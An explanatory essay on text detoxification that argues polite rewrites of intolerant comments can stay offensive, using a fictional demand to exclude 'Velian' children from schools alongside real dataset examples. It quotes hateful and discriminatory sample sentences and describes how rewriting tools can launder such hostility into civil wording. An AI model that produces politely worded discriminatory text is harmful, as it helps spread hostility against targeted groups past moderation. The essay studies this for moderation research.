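# When Rewritten Text Is Still Offensive: Why Polite Rewrites Can Stay Toxic and How to Label Them

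## What rewriting offensive text means, and where it is done

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic but keeps as much of its meaning as possible. People do it by hand when they tone down an angry email before sending it. Researchers have built software for it since the late 2010s, and general chatbots will now do it on request. The source text is the text before rewriting, and the rewrite is the result, whether a person or a model wrote it.

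Offensive text is easy to rewrite when the rudeness is separate from the message, but hard when the message itself is offensive, because a rewrite that keeps the message stays offensive. The new wording may also pass a filter that would have blocked the original.

### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose Perspective API has scored comments for publishers and researchers since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech is distinguished by its target. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page describes it as communication that attacks people, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. International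 human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the same page. "Offensive language" is an even looser term. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats it as an umbrella term that includes hate speech.

Other researchers define the terms differently. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) counts hate speech as one part of toxicity, alongside abusive language and sexual harassment. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) counts only vulgar or profane language as toxic, leaving out deep insults and hatred of groups. One set of dataset definitions collected in *SMARTER* (2025) makes "offensive" and "hate speech" separate categories, so an annotator has to pick one.

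Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions to annotators accepted either one. They also doubt that toxicity drives people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on a site when toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

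*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) goes further and argues that no text is toxic by itself. A slur can be an insult from an outsider, a sign of solidarity within the group, or a quotation in a moderation appeal. The law may protect an utterance that a platform's rules forbid, and two datasets may give it opposite labels, without inconsistency. That seems right, but whoever checks rewrites still needs a written definition, because the choice of definition can decide whether a given rewrite passes.

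### The three aims of detoxification

*ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) treats detoxification as a kind of style transfer, the task of changing how a text sounds while keeping what it says. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) told their annotators that a rewrite should be non-toxic and fluent and should keep as much of the content as possible. They tolerated small mistakes because most of the source texts were social media posts.

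A mild example from the ParaDetox task screens meets all three aims. The source text is "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" and the rewrite is "Do you realize that's wrong?" Most of the offence came from the word "stupid", which was not essential to the message, so the writer can still dismiss the other person's opinion in plain terms.

The aims conflict. Leaving a text unedited preserves its meaning but also its offensive content, while deleting all of it removes both. In one sample pair on the competition page, PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), "delete the page and sh*t up" becomes "delete the page", which is clean and fluent but omits one of the two demands. The organisers multiply the automatic scores for the three aims, so a rewrite that fails completely on one cannot make up for it by doing well on the others.

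### Rewriting by strategy, and a comment it does not fix

A strategy-based rewrite follows a named method. The common ones are:

- Deletion cuts the insult or swear word and leaves the rest alone.
- Substitution swaps a harsh word for a milder one, such as "wrong" for "stupid".
- Rephrasing rebuilds the whole phrase around the same point.
- Softening adds courtesies or hedges, such as "respectfully" or "perhaps".
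- Recasting a claim as an opinion turns a statement about someone else into a statement about what the speaker thinks or feels.

Human rewriters mostly make small, local edits. The ParaDetox workers, who had no special instructions about editing, averaged 1.36 changes per sentence. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to sort the edits in their nine-language collection and found that habits vary by language. English rewriters rephrased 60% of toxic phrases and deleted 27%, Spanish rewriters deleted 60%, and Chinese rewriters rephrased 84%. The organisers of the 2025 competition told annotators to delete only as a last resort.

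Local edits work when the offence is confined to particular words or phrases. A comment about the Velians, a fictional ethnic minority, reads: "Those bloody Velians are vermin. Keep them out of our schools." A polite rewrite might read: "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." The rewrite deletes "bloody" and "vermin", softens the tone with "respectfully", and recasts an order as a feeling. It is fluent and contains no rude words, but it still expresses a wish to keep children out of school because of their ethnicity, and the new word "safer" presents them as a danger.

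Residual offence is offence in the source text that is still present in the rewrite. Whether the rewrite counts as a success depends on how toxicity is defined. The rewrite is clean if toxicity means profanity, but under the United Nations' wording it is discriminatory language about an ethnic group, however polite it is. Dementieva and colleagues note in their account of the 2025 Italian data that non-toxic content may still be hateful.

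The first two aims also conflict in the Velian comment. Its main message is the exclusion of a group, so a rewrite that preserves more of the message also preserves more of the offence. A rewriter could produce something harmless, such as a general remark about school safety, but only by changing what the comment says. Researchers call texts like this comment non-detoxifiable and usually leave them out of their datasets.

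### Where rewriting happens

In a writing assistant, the author asks for the change, such as a calmer email or a more formal complaint, and decides whether to use the result. Tone matters here because an assistant can fail by removing too much as well as too little. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer complaining about a slow delivery. A word filter blocks the message because it contains a word like "trash" or "idiot". An over-polite rewrite gets through, but the service agent misreads it because the anger is gone. Wang, Liu and colleagues wanted a rewrite that stays angry but drops the abuse. All 17 language models they tested had trouble with this in subtler cases, such as insults spelled with emojis or spread over a conversation.

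Platforms usually block toxic messages, but the competition organisers propose showing the user a neutral version instead. *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (2021) describes an early form of this idea. Its instructions told crowd workers that a moderator had found the comments too offensive to allow, and that the researchers wanted to suggest alternatives to the original author. One sample turns a question about how much of a "lying hypocrite" a politician is into a plain statement of distrust.

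A platform can suggest such a rewrite or impose it. Dementieva and colleagues, in the nine-language study, prefer suggestions to forced corrections. A forced correction puts words under the writer's name that the writer didn't choose, and readers may not learn what the original was. Suggestions leave the choice of words to the writer, but they can also help hostile comments get published. If a moderator rejects the Velian comment for its hostility to Velians, a tool that suggests the polite version helps the writer publish the same hostility.

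The third setting is the production of training data. A developer has a program rewrite toxic passages in bulk, then trains a language model on the results. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes such a pipeline and warns that cautious methods can leave subtle toxicity intact, while aggressive ones can damage fluency or meaning. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a run on 20,000 samples from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups, after which a classifier rated 0.01% of the output toxic. This very low figure is reliable only if the classifier can recognise polite hostility. An error here also spreads further than one in an email, since the model may learn from it and nobody may ever read the individual rewrite.

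### What "label" can mean

People in these settings use the word "label" for three different things.

An annotation is a tag on a text in a dataset. In the nine-language study, for instance, annotators marked each Chinese sentence as neutral, toxic but rewritable, or toxic and impossible to rewrite. Researchers use annotations in their work and to train models, and the person who wrote the text will probably never see them.

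A moderation decision determines what happens to a post. A moderator who marks the polite Velian comment as hate speech may remove it, rank it lower or pass it to a colleague, and the outcome matters to the author.

A notice is a message to readers about a text's origin or status, such as a line under a post stating that AI edited it. It need not include a judgement of the content. Readers who saw "edited with AI" under the Velian rewrite, for example, would still not know what the original comment called for.

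The three can conflict for the same text. An annotator may mark a rewrite as still offensive even though a moderator has left it up and readers see it without any notice. Annotations also affect moderation, because developers train classifiers on them and platforms act on the classifiers' scores. If annotators mark polite hostility as clean, the classifiers will tend to miss it.

### From word lists to language models

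The earliest systems deleted or replaced words that appeared on lists of bad words. This takes little computation but often leaves broken sentences. From 2018, researchers trained neural networks on separate collections of toxic and neutral text, without matched pairs. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the word choices of a toxic and a non-toxic language model to find words worth replacing. It targeted subtle toxicity and microaggressions, which most of the field avoided, and human judges preferred its rewrites 2.1 times as often as those of earlier systems. In the same year, ParaDetox provided matched pairs, with human rewrites of more than 12,000 English sentences, and models trained on them beat the earlier methods by a wide margin. Large language models then made it possible to get a usable rewrite from an instruction and a few examples.

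Much of this work has been done in shared tasks, competitions in which teams build systems for the same data. The TextDetox project lists three: a Russian one in 2022, then multilingual ones in 2024 and 2025 at PAN, a series of events on analyzing digital text. The 2024 task covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. The 2025 task added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each language had 600 toxic test sentences, and each of the original nine also had 400 training pairs.

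PAN restricted the task to explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or rude words in a text that still has some neutral content. It excluded sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group, reasoning that rewriting can hardly make the intent of such texts non-toxic. The Velian comment falls outside the task under that rule.

Some of the data did not fit this distinction. Wang and colleagues complain that many Chinese sentences in the multilingual collection contain hate speech or attacks on identity, which they say makes the evaluation misleading. In the German part, the most frequent toxic terms include a word for asylum seekers and a slur against refugees. The Italian organisers used tweets that earlier researchers had collected to study misogyny and hostility to gay and transgender people.

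No team matched the human rewrites on the main automatic ranking in 2025. The top team fine-tuned Google's Gemma model. Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Saeidi Kelishami and colleagues (2025), in *MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, trained no model but came second on the nine languages with training pairs. They prompted DeepSeek for mild, neutral and formal versions of each sentence and used automatic scores to choose among them. When the organisers had a language model judge the entries instead, some systems outscored the human rewriters in five languages, including English. These results are good for removing swearing and insults, but they are weak evidence about hostile content in clean language, because the competition aimed to exclude it.

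PAN dropped the task the following year, and none of the five tasks on CLEF's *PAN* page for 2026 concerns detoxification. Research has continued elsewhere, and *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) extends it to two African languages. *TIDIER* (2026), published in November, tests whether a hateful idea in an image-generator prompt remains after the prompt is reworded. In its experiments, keyword matching scored 0.91 out of 1 at detecting explicit hate and 0.41 at detecting implicit hate, where the reader has to infer the hostility.

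Perspective API, the field's usual tool for measuring toxicity, is also shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the API. They report that it systematically missed implicit hate speech, so its scores were never a safe test for a rewrite like the Velian one.

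## Why a polite rewrite can still be offensive

Rude words are only part of what makes the Velian comment offensive. The commenter also makes a claim about an ethnic group, assumes some things, hints at others, and demands that children be excluded from school.

### Incivility and intolerance

Researchers who study political discussion distinguish incivility, which is an offensive tone (insults, swearing, contempt), from intolerance, which is content that denies a group equal standing, rights or safety, in whatever tone. The two often occur together, but *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) classed 6% of the memes it examined as civil in tone and intolerant in content.

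Under the test in Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* (2022), a comment is merely uncivil if removing a vulgar word or an insult makes it civil "without changing its substance". Such an edit can't fix an intolerant comment. One of Rossini's examples is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. This view contains no rude words, and it would still mean taking a right away from a group however gently a writer phrased it.

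Rossini also studied where rudeness and intolerance appear in public comments on news websites and a news organisation's Facebook page. Rude comments tended to come with reasons and with replies to people who disagreed. Intolerant comments were more likely in threads where participants already agreed, and they often concerned minorities. These are correlations, and rudeness does discourage some people from joining a discussion. But if Rossini is right, a tool that removes only rudeness addresses the less harmful problem.

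Ordinary readers seem to mind content more than tone, at least when the content is blunt. In *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments* (2023), Kümpel and Unkel showed experimentally varied comments to 964 German internet users. Offensive stereotypes and violent threats made readers rate a comment as more offensive and more harmful to society, and made them more inclined to delete it. Profanity and attacks on an argument did not have these effects. But a violent threat is not polite, so the experiment doesn't show how readers react to politely worded intolerance.

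### The layers in which offence can sit

A rewriter needs a more specific term than "content". The source text, "Those bloody Velians are vermin. Keep them out of our schools", can offend in at least six ways.

The word "bloody" shows how the writer feels and describes nothing about Velians. Linguists call such words expressives. Potts, in *The expressive dimension* (2007), argued that they differ in kind from descriptive words and change the mood of a conversation as soon as someone says them. The handbook chapter *Expressive meaning* explains the theory with Potts's sentence "That bastard Kresge is famous". A listener can deny the fame by objecting "No, that's not true, hardly anyone knows him". But the objection "No, that's not true, he's a wonderful person" sounds wrong, because the speaker never offered "bastard" as a claim to confirm or deny.

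Potts represents the feeling as a triple ⟨a r b⟩, where a is the person who has the feeling, b is its object, and r is a range between −1 and 1 that represents how negative or positive the feeling is and how strong. A new expressive adds a triple or narrows the range of an existing one. "Bloody Velians" would put the writer's attitude near the negative end, and more swearing would narrow the range further. This fits the way swearing builds up. "Damn, I left my damn keys in the damn car" sounds angrier with each "damn", but repeating "I'm angry" three times sounds odd. On this theory, deleting "bloody" is a perfect edit because it removes an attitude and leaves every description unchanged.

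"Vermin," by contrast, expresses contempt but also claims that Velians are harmful and fit for removal. This asserted claim is part of the content by the Kresge test, because a reader can sensibly answer "No, they aren't." Replacing "vermin" with a milder noun will usually assert a milder version of the same claim.

A comment can also offend through presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted without stating it. In this comment, "our schools" assumes that the schools belong to a "we" that excludes Velians. People tend to leave presuppositions unchallenged even when they disagree with the sentence. Someone who replies "No, let them into our schools" defends the Velians but repeats the assumption.

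Some theorists think contempt itself can be presupposed. *Expressive presuppositions*, a reply to Potts, treats expressives as presuppositions about the speaker's state of mind, which the speaker makes true simply by using the word. Marques, in *The Expression of Hate in Hate Speech*, applies a similar idea to hate speech as a whole. On her account, hate speech expresses hate by presupposing it, and if it succeeds, the conversation continues as though the hatred were warranted. If that is right, deleting the swear word may not remove even the hatred, because a remark without an expressive can presuppose the same attitude.

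The comment never gives a reason for keeping Velians out, but a reader supplies one anyway, perhaps that they are dirty or dangerous. The philosopher Paul Grice called this conversational implicature. Listeners assume that a remark has a point, and work out what the speaker must mean for it to have one. In the polite rewrite, saying that the schools would be "safer" without Velian children leads readers to infer that those children make the schools unsafe now. Speakers can disown an implicature of this sort ("I never said they were dangerous"), but they can't take back the contempt in a swear word. The rewrite therefore keeps the hostility and makes some of it easier to deny by moving it from explicit words into an inference.

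*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) breaks such an inference into steps. In one example, the text states only a shared value ("Groups that increase crime harm the community") and a claim that a particular group increases crime in the town. The reader combines the two and concludes that the group harms the community. The reader then applies an unspoken rule, that people should control whatever causes harm, and concludes that the group should go. In the Velian case, the shared value is that children should be safe at school, and the claim is that Velian children make it less safe.

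None of these steps is logically guaranteed, and a fact about Velian pupils could stop the inference at any point. Su and colleagues use relevance theory to explain why the inference is still persuasive. The theory treats an inference's relevance as proportional to its effect divided by the mental effort it takes. Here, an appeal to safety increases the effect by making the conclusion feel important, and a familiar stereotype reduces the effort needed to reach it.

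A comment can also offend by generalising. "Velians are vermin" contains neither "all" nor "some". Linguists call such sentences generics, and they can be true despite exceptions: "Ducks lay eggs" is true although drakes don't. So the writer won't think a kind Velian neighbour refutes the comment. But generalising about people isn't always seriously offensive. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 53,622 French forum comments, built with the help of a language model that scored each comment for toxicity from 0 to 10. The scoring guide gives a 2 to "Boomers don't understand TikTok", a 3 to a remark that Parisians are always complaining, and a 5 to a dismissive generalisation about trans people. All three generalise, so the score has to depend on what the comment says and about whom.

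Lastly, a comment can do something as well as say something. "Keep them out" is a demand for exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* describes the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan's comparison of some hate speech to a "Whites Only" sign at a hotel. Putting up the sign is an act of discrimination, whatever further harm it causes. A sign reading "We kindly invite non-white guests to seek accommodation elsewhere" would be the same act. Threats can also be worded politely ("It would be a shame if anything happened to your shop"), and so can mockery, which is often phrased as exaggerated praise.

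The comparison with the hotel sign is limited because a hotel owner has the power to turn guests away, while an anonymous commenter can only urge others to adopt a rule. A head teacher who wrote the Velian comment in an admissions letter would be enacting one. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can separate what an utterance does from its effects, because what it does often depends on how an audience takes it.

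### What changes when a neutral word replaces a slur

The Velian comment contains no slur. If it did, the obvious edit would be to replace the slur with "Velians". Whether that edit would preserve the meaning depends on what slurs mean, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the main accounts.

Chris Hom holds that a slur has derogatory content, drawn from a racist ideology and the practices that go with it. On this view, the slur's meaning includes a claim about how people should treat the group. Replacing it with a neutral word removes that claim, so the rewrite is less offensive but loses some of the meaning. Robin Jeshion doubts that a single word can encode so much. For Jeshion, a slur refers to the same group as the neutral word, but also expresses contempt for its members and treats membership as the core of who they are. Replacing the slur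 with the neutral word keeps the reference but removes the contempt and that view of its members.

Other accounts locate the offence further from the word's meaning. Elisabeth Camp thinks a slur commits the speaker to a hostile way of seeing the whole group, and Geoff Nunberg thinks it signals loyalty to the people who see the group that way. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that a slur offends because using it breaks a ban that relevant people have placed on the word. If they are right, replacing the slur with a neutral word removes the offence without changing the meaning, which would make it the ideal detoxifying edit. But Lauren Ashwell argues that gendered slurs such as "slut" have no neutral counterpart, so a rewriter would have no word to replace them with.

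These accounts matter for scoring meaning preservation, but the Velian comment remains offensive under all of them. "Keep Velians out of our schools" uses the neutral name and still demands exclusion. Hom's and Camp's accounts even suggest how a rewrite could be worse than the original. A writer who removes the slur can state the ideology behind it in polite language, for instance by claiming that Velian children make schools less safe.

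### Hate speech in civil language

Philosophers of law have asked whether a hostile message is still hate speech when it is worded politely. The encyclopedia entry compares "Arabs out of France" with "Only French Nationals should occupy France", assuming for the sake of argument that the two mean roughly the same thing. Whether the milder sentence counts as hate speech depends on the definition. Robert Post, a US legal scholar, lists four ways to define hate speech: by its words, its ideas, its harm, or its connection to human dignity.

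Under a definition based on words, the polite Velian rewrite is not offensive. Arguably, neither is "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, and this seems a good reason to reject the definition. Under a definition based on ideas, two sentences that convey the same hatred are equally offensive, but someone must decide which ideas count as hateful. Under a definition based on harm, the milder sentence is offensive if it is likely to create a hostile or intimidating environment, and that likelihood can vary from place to place.

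The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues for defining hate speech as an attack on people's dignity, or "basic social standing", meaning their recognition as equals with the same rights as everyone else. Flyers that read "Muslims Out!" threaten the public assurance that Muslims can live there on equal terms. Waldron calls this harm "a sort of slow-acting poison" because it builds up through many small messages. In this account, a message can do this harm without being rude. A measured letter to the local paper arguing that schools would be safer without Velian children also tells Velian families that they are not accepted as equals in the town. The letter may also stay in view longer than a crude poster, since fewer people will want to take it down.

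### A simple model

A small formula makes the problem easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let w be the offence in the wording and c the offence in the content, each between 0 and 1. Then

offence = max(w, c)

A text's offensiveness score is the higher of w and c. Suppose a moderator rejects anything that scores 0.5 or more. "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" might have w = 0.6 and c = 0.2, so it scores 0.6 and fails. Replacing "stupid" with "wrong" lowers w to 0.1. The score is now 0.2, the value of c, and the rewrite passes.

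The Velian comment might have w = 0.9 and c = 0.8. The polite rewrite lowers w to 0.1, but the score falls only to 0.8. Making the rewrite more polite won't lower the score further, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning doesn't change c, and the score can't be lower than c. Such a rewrite works only if c was already below the threshold.

Averaging the two numbers would give the polite Velian rewrite a score of (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45, and it would pass because its politeness would offset part of the exclusion. Taking the maximum prevents this offset. The scoring guide of Delaval and colleagues follows a similar logic. It gives a 6 to a crude insult aimed at one person and a 7 to the statement that being trans is a mental pathology, even though that statement contains no swearing.

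### Six rewrites of the Velian comment

The table shows six rewrites of the source text, each a typical use of a different strategy. In practice, rewriters often combine several strategies.

| Strategy | Result | Gone | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the insult | "Keep those Velians out of our schools." | Swearing; the claim that Velians are vermin | "Our" schools; the hint that Velians do harm; the generalisation; the demand for exclusion |
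| Use a neutral term | "Velians are a problem. Keep them out of our schools." | Swearing; the comparison with pests | A hostile claim about Velians in general; "our" schools; the hint of harm; the demand |
| Soften | "Perhaps it would be better if Velians did not attend our schools." | Swearing; the pest claim; the tone of command | "Our" schools; the hint of harm; the generalisation; a proposal to exclude |
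| Recast as opinion | "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." | Swearing; the pest claim; the command | "Our" schools; the generalisation; a stronger hint of danger; support for exclusion |
| Recast as a question | "Wouldn't our schools be safer without Velian children?" | Swearing; the pest claim; the command; any direct assertion | "Our" schools; the generalisation; the hint of danger; pressure towards exclusion |
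| State only the underlying worry | "I am worried about safety in our schools." | All of the hostile layers, along with any mention of Velians | Nothing hostile, unless the context supplies it |

Deleting "vermin" removes the asserted claim along with the insult, while replacing it with "a problem" keeps a weaker form of the claim. For an ordinary insult, this loss might count against deletion. It hardly matters for the Velian comment, because both edits leave the demand for exclusion intact.

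Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed in the 1970s and 1980s, helps explain why softening does so little. In this theory, everyone in a conversation has "face", roughly a wish for approval and for freedom from imposition. Orders and criticism threaten face, and hedges, apologies and signs of deference make up for the threat. Brown and Levinson estimate how serious a threat is by adding together the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. The higher the total, the more politeness the speaker needs.

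Politeness mainly protects the hearer's face. When a resident writes "I respectfully feel" in a letter to the school board, the respect is for the board, not the Velian families the letter is about. A Velian parent who reads it will see someone being considerate to the board about keeping their child out of school.

Recasting the claim as an opinion also makes it harder to answer. A reader can answer "Velians are vermin" with "No, they aren't." But "I feel our schools would be safer" reports a feeling, and nobody else is in a position to deny that the writer has it. The accusation in "safer" may even have raised c in the model.

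The question "Wouldn't our schools be safer?" implies that the answer is yes. It also treats the presence of Velian children as open to debate, so anyone who objects has to defend it. Because the question makes no direct claim, it looks the most innocent of the first five rewrites, and a writer accused of hostility can reply that they were only asking.

The last rewrite removes the offence by dropping the claim. It also implies that the writer is worried about safety. That may be true, but if the writer just dislikes Velians, the rewrite has invented a reasonable concern for them.

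Some examples that Hallinan and colleagues present as successes work the same way. One source text complains about living somewhere with "so many black people around". Their system changes this to "so many people around", which is harmless because the racist remark has become one about crowding. Hallinan and colleagues also say that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate, and that trying to keep only the non-toxic part risks minimising the speech of marginalised groups.

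### When the courtesy carries the hostility

In the examples so far, politeness is added to a hostile message, but it can also be the means of conveying one. Delaval and colleagues list fifteen categories that guided their analysis of implicit toxicity, and at least five suit a polite or reasonable tone well. The Velian examples here are invented.

- Deceptive benevolence presents a hateful proposition in a polite, rational or kindly form. "Velian children would surely be happier among their own people."
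- Microaggression is an apparently neutral remark that conveys condescension or stigma. "Your son is so well behaved for a Velian."
- Pseudo-rational manipulation uses a show of science or logic to make a toxic position seem normal. "Any serious risk assessment has to start with the share of Velian pupils."
- Toxic inversion swaps the roles of oppressor and oppressed to play down discrimination. "Why must our children suffer so that Velians can feel included?"
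- Normalisation presents a stigmatising idea as natural or harmless. "It's only natural for parents to prefer a school without Velians."

Softening these further is pointless because they contain no harsh wording. The praise in the second one is insulting because good behaviour is worth remarking on only if one expects Velians to behave badly. The French scoring guide gives a similar remark, "You speak well for an Arab guy", a 4, which is higher than its score for calling someone a klutz. A system that judges text by how friendly the words are could classify the insult as kind.

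Rewriting tools can produce this kind of text by accident. A tool that must keep the meaning of "Keep them out of our schools" and also sound considerate may present the exclusion as being for the Velians' own good. This is a form of toxicity laundering, which means getting harmful content accepted by wording it politely, intentionally or not. A well-meaning user who asks for a kinder version may get more effective propaganda than the original.

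Sincere concern can look similar to a polite rewrite that is still offensive. A teacher might write that Velian pupils are unhappy at the school because other children bully them. Like a writer who says Velians would be happier elsewhere, the teacher is talking about their happiness, but the teacher identifies the bullies as the problem. It helps to look at what the text proposes and who would bear the burden. If it proposes that the Velians leave, there is reason to doubt that the kindness is sincere.

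### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that a rewriter can change wording and content separately, but often changing one also changes the other. If Hom is right about slurs, replacing a slur lowers both w and c. The same goes for replacing "vermin", which carries both contempt and a claim.

Rudeness probably makes a text more offensive even when its content is already worse than its wording, and taking the maximum ignores this. In *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment with 2,000 participants in each of Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US. It uses mock social media posts that vary in their target, in their tone (civil or uncivil), and in whether they are discriminatory, hateful or threatening. They hypothesized that readers would judge intolerance more harshly when it is uncivil. If this hypothesis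 holds, a better formula would be max(w, c) + k × min(w, c), with k a small positive number. Politeness would then lower the score slightly, but the main result would stand because the score still couldn't fall below c.

Tone also changes how readers judge content. *Misreading uncivil and intolerant antiimmigration content in digital spheres* (2025) reports a survey of 4,041 people in Austria, France, Hungary and Sweden. They rated rude anti-immigration content as more intolerant than explicitly intolerant content. Respondents who had recently posted online hate were worse at telling the two apart.

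This seems to conflict with Kümpel and Unkel, whose German readers reacted to intolerance but not to profanity. The materials may explain the difference, since stereotypes and violent threats are easier to recognise as hostile than a sober argument for exclusion. Either way, human reviewers won't catch all the polite hate that filters miss, because some reviewers will take a calm tone as a sign of moderate content.

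Context also changes both numbers. *Incivility Does Not Exist*, a study of political attacks, found that people see an uncivil attack as more uncivil when the candidate making it has a reputation for aggression, and when the campaign is already full of incivility. People with authoritarian tendencies or populist beliefs saw less incivility. So w depends on more than the words, and two careful annotators could reasonably give different values.

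A polite rewrite can still be offensive if it keeps a coded term, because a rewriter who doesn't know the code sees no reason to remove it. These codes, known as dogwhistles, mean one thing to insiders and another to outsiders. On some French forums, for example, commenters sarcastically write "Swedes" to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. Delaval and colleagues show a comment about what "teachers and Swedes" cost, which the language model in their pipeline interpreted as a price comparison.

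Even the sixth rewrite, "I am worried about safety in our schools", can be offensive in some contexts. It is a harmless comment about the building when posted under an article about a school roof, but under the question "Should we admit Velian children?" it reads as an answer, and readers can infer everything the rewrite removed.

### When offensive content may be a legitimate opinion

Many people find firm views on immigration offensive, whichever side those views are on. A critic can fairly ask whether "offensive content" means anything more than "an opinion I dislike", and whether a rule against it would let moderators shut down one side of a political argument. Delaval and colleagues report that one dilemma for the ToxiFrench annotators was whether a stance on immigration was really toxic or "simply a viewpoint I reject".

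Whether someone takes offence shouldn't be the test. The philosopher Renée Bolinger distinguishes between offence that an audience actually takes, offence that an utterance warrants, and offence that is rational to take given what the audience knows. Actual offence varies with the audience, so it is a poor basis for a rule. Warranted offence is a better basis, and the definition of intolerance helps specify when offence is warranted by focusing on whether the text denies a group equal standing, rights or safety.

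Someone could write, "The council should admit no more pupils until it has hired more teachers." That policy would keep some Velian children out, and their parents might well resent it. But it would apply to every child, and people could use facts about class sizes to argue for or against it. The polite Velian rewrite selects children by ethnicity, so no figure about class sizes could support it, and its targets could satisfy it only by no longer being Velian.

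That handles the clear cases, but it helps less with a proposal such as "Children who don't yet speak the national language should spend their first year in separate classes." If nearly all of those children are Velian, one reader will see a teaching method and another will see segregation, and either could be right. Evidence about how well separate classes work and knowledge of the writer's purpose would both help, but someone checking a single rewritten sentence usually has neither.

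Waldron's definition has a related problem. It covers any speech that challenges a group's basic standing, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes hate speech harder to tell apart from contentious political speech. Good annotation can't remove all the doubt either. When the main ToxiFrench annotator went back over 500 comments, nearly 10% of the answers were some form of "maybe", and a second annotator agreed with the first on about 90% of labels.

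A rule that protects any opinion that respects what Post calls "the decencies of controversy", as social norms define them, is especially unsuitable for rewriting, because a rewriting tool makes controversial opinions sound decent. The rule is also unfair to the people most affected, since a small minority has little influence over what its society counts as decent. Rossini points out that people in power have long used demands for civility to silence minorities. A Velian parent who writes "Let our kids into the bloody school, you bigots" is uncivil but asks only for equal treatment. A rule about tone would block that comment and allow "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children."

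## Deciding whether to rewrite, block or leave a text alone

Before rewriting an offensive text, someone has to decide whether an inoffensive version could keep its meaning. If none could, the text is non-detoxifiable. The answer depends on how inoffensive the result must be and how much of the meaning it must keep. The Velian comment is non-detoxifiable only if the rewrite has to meet both requirements.

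### Comments that crowd workers could not fix

Researchers first ran into this problem when they paid people to rewrite toxic comments and found that the workers needed a way to refuse. Workers for *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* were warned that the task could be hard and were given three check boxes: one for comments that nobody could rewrite, one for edits that had changed the meaning, and one for comments that were already fine.

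Five workers tried to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences. Workers changed the sentence and didn't mark it as impossible to rewrite in only 427 of the 2,500 answers (17.1%). The rate was low partly because comments made up entirely of insults, identity attacks or threats leave nothing to rephrase. But the researchers also had trouble checking the quality of the work, so the figure doesn't mean that 83% of toxic comments can't be detoxified.

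The researchers' own model could not refuse to rewrite a text, and some of its rewrites reversed the writer's position. It changed "stupid comment" to "interesting comment" and an obscenity about the flag to "i love the flag". The researchers attribute these reversals to the training data, in which toxic comments also tended to be negative. As a result, the model replaced some attacks with support, where a person would have written polite disagreement.

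For ParaDetox, Logacheva and colleagues gave workers an "I can't rewrite the text" option, with a list of possible reasons: the text was meaningless, it wasn't offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning. Workers earned money for this answer only if at least one other worker agreed, which discouraged them from skipping hard sentences.

Workers produced usable rewrites for 12,610 of 21,000 sentences. The other 8,390 include sentences that workers refused to rewrite and sentences whose rewrites failed later checks. Workers produced usable rewrites for 4,947 of 7,000 Reddit sentences but only 3,054 of 7,000 from Jigsaw's dataset. Common swear words accounted for about 3% of the edits to the Jigsaw sentences, compared with more than a fifth for Reddit and Twitter, so the offence in the Jigsaw sentences usually came from something harder to remove than a swear word.

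No worker could detoxify the sentence "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". It has no swear words, and the claim itself is offensive. Other refusals are less clear. Logacheva and colleagues give "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" as an example of offensive content, but "It isn't hard to figure out" arguably makes the same point.

The workers' reasons weren't always reliable either. They classed "that guy knew how to kill commies like nobodys business!" as unclear, although its meaning is plain. They found no toxicity in "youre implying, therefore, that women ought to stay away from all black men". They may be right if the writer was objecting to someone else's racism, but nobody can tell without the rest of the conversation. Some workers also replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, which suggests they mistook an unpleasant subject for an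 offensive remark.

### A warning when the meaning changes

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, turned the workers' check box into software. Their system, DetoxLLM, handles a toxic text in three steps:

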